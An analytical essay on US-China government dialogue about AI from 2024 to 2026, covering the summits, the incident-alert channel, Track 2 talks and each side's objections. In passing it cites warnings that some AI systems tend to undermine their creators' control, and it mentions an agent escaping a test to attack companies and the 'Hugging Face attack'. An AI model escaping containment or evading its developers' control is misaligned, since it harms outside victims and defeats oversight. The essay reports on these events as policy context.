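The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes them as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Participants were less satisfied, because the Americans had come to discuss misuse and frontier risk, while the Chinese delegation had come to complain about American restrictions. Geopolitechs notes that a few months later the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

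In November 2024, in Lima, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have led to this agreement, and Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with it. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping it. After Trump returned to office, the planned second round of talks never reached the agenda.

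### How Mythos helped to restart the talks

Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026. On 24 April an American Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. According to Fudan University, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the visit that there had been "a step change" within a month in what a single model could do. Bessent led the American side on AI, so his remark is fairly good evidence that Mythos had changed minds in Washington.

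Geopolitechs suggests two reasons why American officials would go to Beijing over a dangerous American model. If Washington makes its companies submit their best models for review, those models will come out later and Chinese ones will catch up, unless China requires reviews too. And if Washington restricts access to a model that can break into computers while a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one, criminals will use the Chinese one. Both arguments depend largely on China being close behind, and the US government's testing centre had reportedly put DeepSeek V4 only about eight months behind the leading American models.

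On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that used Mythos as an example of fast-growing AI capabilities. The essay cited the *International AI Safety Report* and warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. It said only China and the United States had the resources to lead an international response. Few documents connect Western safety writing to Chinese foreign policy debate so directly, although the essay is not government policy.

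Mythos also gave China a reason to compete. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) reports that Chinese officials asked for access to the model and did not get it. Concern for China's own defences came with "renewed urgency" to develop comparable offensive tools. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that agents and computing power would decide who won. A government that sees Mythos mainly as a weapon might want talks about who else can get such a system, but care little about whether its owner can control it.

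The summit took place in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the way home Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they started after eighteen.

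### Two records of the same meetings

The talks finally happened in New York on 20 September, alongside trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. Four days later Trump and Xi met in Washington. That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice. A few hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

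The two governments describe these meetings, and the next one in Shenzhen, differently, in ways that matter to anyone trying to hold either government to its promises.

| Meeting in 2026 | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | "Constructive exchanges" and an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet; Bessent announced a "protocol" on television |
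| New York, 20 September | "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues" | Bessent proposed alerts about AI incidents that affect national security |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", meeting next in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Bessent reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

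The May omission is the oddest. Bessent ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, yet the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. China's account of the New York talks was almost as brief. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only the sentence in the table on the subject.

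After the Washington summit, both governments published the same two results, a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. The new name could mislead readers of Western safety writing, because Trump uses it for AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not have to be about superintelligence in the usual sense.

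The channel is the most concrete promise of the year, but the governments have left most of its details unspecified. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If another American agent escaped from a test and attacked companies outside China, Washington could treat this as a domestic matter and send no alert, and Beijing could consider that a breach of the agreement. On 2 December Gong Ke was still asking the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

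Ahead of Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bring the dialogue closer to what Western safety authors have asked for. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) then reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed how to define it. He also rejected global AI regulation during the trip, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

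AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the promise about military decisions, which comes from a television interview Bessent gave after returning home. If Bessent described it correctly, it extends the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to every military use of AI. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither military AI nor guardrails. It reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure human control, but not that they had agreed to do so. The report is short and may leave things out. Still, Chinese officials could easily disown a promise that only an American has described. The word "involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list of hundreds.

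### What unofficial talks contributed

The incident channel had supporters in Track 2 talks well before the two governments adopted it. In July 2025 Concordia AI, two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, whose Tsinghua centre was one of the hosts, proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, warning that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In November Bessent gave a similar reason for the dialogue, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

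The idea for the alert system may have passed from experts to governments. But Bessent's team proposed it, so any influence may have come through American participants rather than Tsinghua. Officials who wanted to prevent an accidental conflict could also easily have copied the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow without hearing the idea at a workshop.

Participants in unofficial "Track 2" talks have described the danger in much stronger terms than governments have. In the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and others warned that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. They asked for red lines on AI behaviour that other countries could verify. No US-China agreement so far includes a red line on what a model may do.

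### Chinese objections and American answers

Chinese analysts mainly object that Washington wants help with safety while trying to hold back Chinese AI. Some think the United States proposes shared limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Researchers at Fudan call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". In May Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a capable chip but not the company's best, to about ten Chinese companies. Washington required a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and hidden backdoors. None of the chips had arrived when the Fudan researchers wrote.

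American officials don't accept that America's lead in AI is a problem for the talks. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge chips to a country that might copy them and overtake the United States. Washington tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, advises both sides not to spend the talks on export controls and distillation. It argues that the talks require self-interest, not trust, because an AI that caused nationwide chaos would also threaten the Communist Party's rule. That threat gives Beijing a good reason to want information about American laboratories, but a weaker reason to accept limits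 on its own laboratories if the Party thinks it has them under control.

Inspection is the next difficulty, because of Chinese fears that it would be used for espionage. Geopolitechs expects China to treat any proposal for deep access to a model as crossing a red line. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging testing methods and incident reports, but says China will not be "folded passively" into rules that the United States defines alone. American experts answer that the two countries could cooperate on testing, standards and risk frameworks without sharing their core models or sensitive technical details. That would protect secrets, but each government would have to trust the other's results.

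China also wants to work through the United Nations. A two-country arrangement could damage its claim to speak for developing countries, which would have no say in it. In September Pakistan, a founding member of the new Chinese-led organisation, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The Trump administration holds the opposite position just as firmly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two governments can agree on a telephone line because it fits both positions, but a treaty would require one of them to give way on where to negotiate it.

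Chinese analysts also doubt that American promises last. They worry that Congress or the next president could abandon an agreement after China has made concessions, then use the same agreement to accuse China of breaking it. They have grounds for this worry, since the Geneva process stopped when the US administration changed. The Americans have no convincing answer, because no administration can bind the next one without a treaty or a law. They can reasonably reply that China would lose little if an agreement such as an incident channel collapsed.

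In late August 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting out two conditions that observers took to be Beijing's terms for the September talks. The first was to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The second was for Washington to prove that its rules bind American companies too, by investigating them, publishing the rules and allowing outside audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has largely met the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, an Illinois law will require audits from 2028, and Washington had taken Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks while exempting Chinese open-weight models from review. But the federal review framework is secret, so a Chinese official cannot confirm what it requires of American companies.

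### Signals or performance?

In a July 2026 memo, MIRI finds that China's statements have shown a consistent willingness to work with others on governing AI since at least 2017. The memo quotes Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

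The memo shows that senior officials have said such things repeatedly to foreign audiences, which makes it hard to dismiss any one speech as a slip. It is less useful as evidence of what agreements they would sign. Only seven of its 12 items come from governments, and the rest are mostly the views of scholars such as Zeng Yi and Xiao. The officials ask for frameworks, rules and coordination, but none of them offers to delay a Chinese model or let foreigners inspect one.

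Sceptics expect little more than talk. According to ChinaFile's contributor, they argue that Beijing has a long record of dissembling in arms control and military talks, and will use the dialogue as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The Geneva talks support this view. The contributor replies that China takes AI risk more seriously than it did in 2024 and that the Lima agreement shows limited progress is possible. The contributor would start with biological weapons, which neither country wants terrorists to make, perhaps by having both screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would test Beijing's intentions better than another declaration, because outsiders could see whether Chinese DNA suppliers had changed their practices.

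American behaviour makes the two readings hard to tell apart. While Washington rejects international rules, Beijing can call for them with little risk of having to obey them, and look responsible to the rest of the world. Xi would probably have given the same speech at the White House whether his government was sincere or cynical. Roytburg notes that his words there about human control echoed what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier, but he need not have taken the idea from them, since China had included it in its 2023 initiative.

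Slowing down AI development raises the same problem. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to ask their Chinese counterparts directly whether China was open to pacing AI development. The results the two governments announced that month do not mention pacing. If China had refused, the sceptics would have had a stronger case, and if it had agreed with conditions, Bessent could have tested the offer.

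### Does Western advocacy work in China?

Even if some Chinese officials are sincere, Western campaigners may not be able to persuade the rest with the methods they use at home. Those methods rely heavily on public pressure. Employees sign open letters (such as the July letter from AI company employees), researchers resign and explain why, voters write to legislators, and state prosecutors open investigations. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek's staff publishing a letter like the July one to the Chinese government, when one of them held back even in a personal blog post.

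Private persuasion by respected scientists seems to suit China better. When Hinton visited Shanghai in July 2025, he met a vice minister of science and technology and the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo. The official accounts record agreement that AI needs both development and safety, but not which dangers Hinton described, so it is impossible to tell whether the meetings changed anything.

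Signed warnings from scientists evidently work in China, at least as a way for senior experts to state a position. Zeng signed the 2023 call for a pause, and Yao, Xue and Fu have all signed joint statements with foreigners. Such warnings don't put public pressure on officials, and they are poorly received when an American company appears to benefit.

Another approach is to rely less on argument. One ChinaFile contributor thinks Chinese laboratories still look to Silicon Valley to define the frontier, and that they all began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic treated it as the key to recursive self-improvement. If so, they may pay more attention to what American companies do about safety than to what American essayists recommend. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly thinks a good way to influence China is to "honestly show what we're observing", and considers the Hugging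 Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control could look like. TC260's drafters had to describe that attack from press and industry reports. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to open with a technical briefing on it, with time for Chinese questions.
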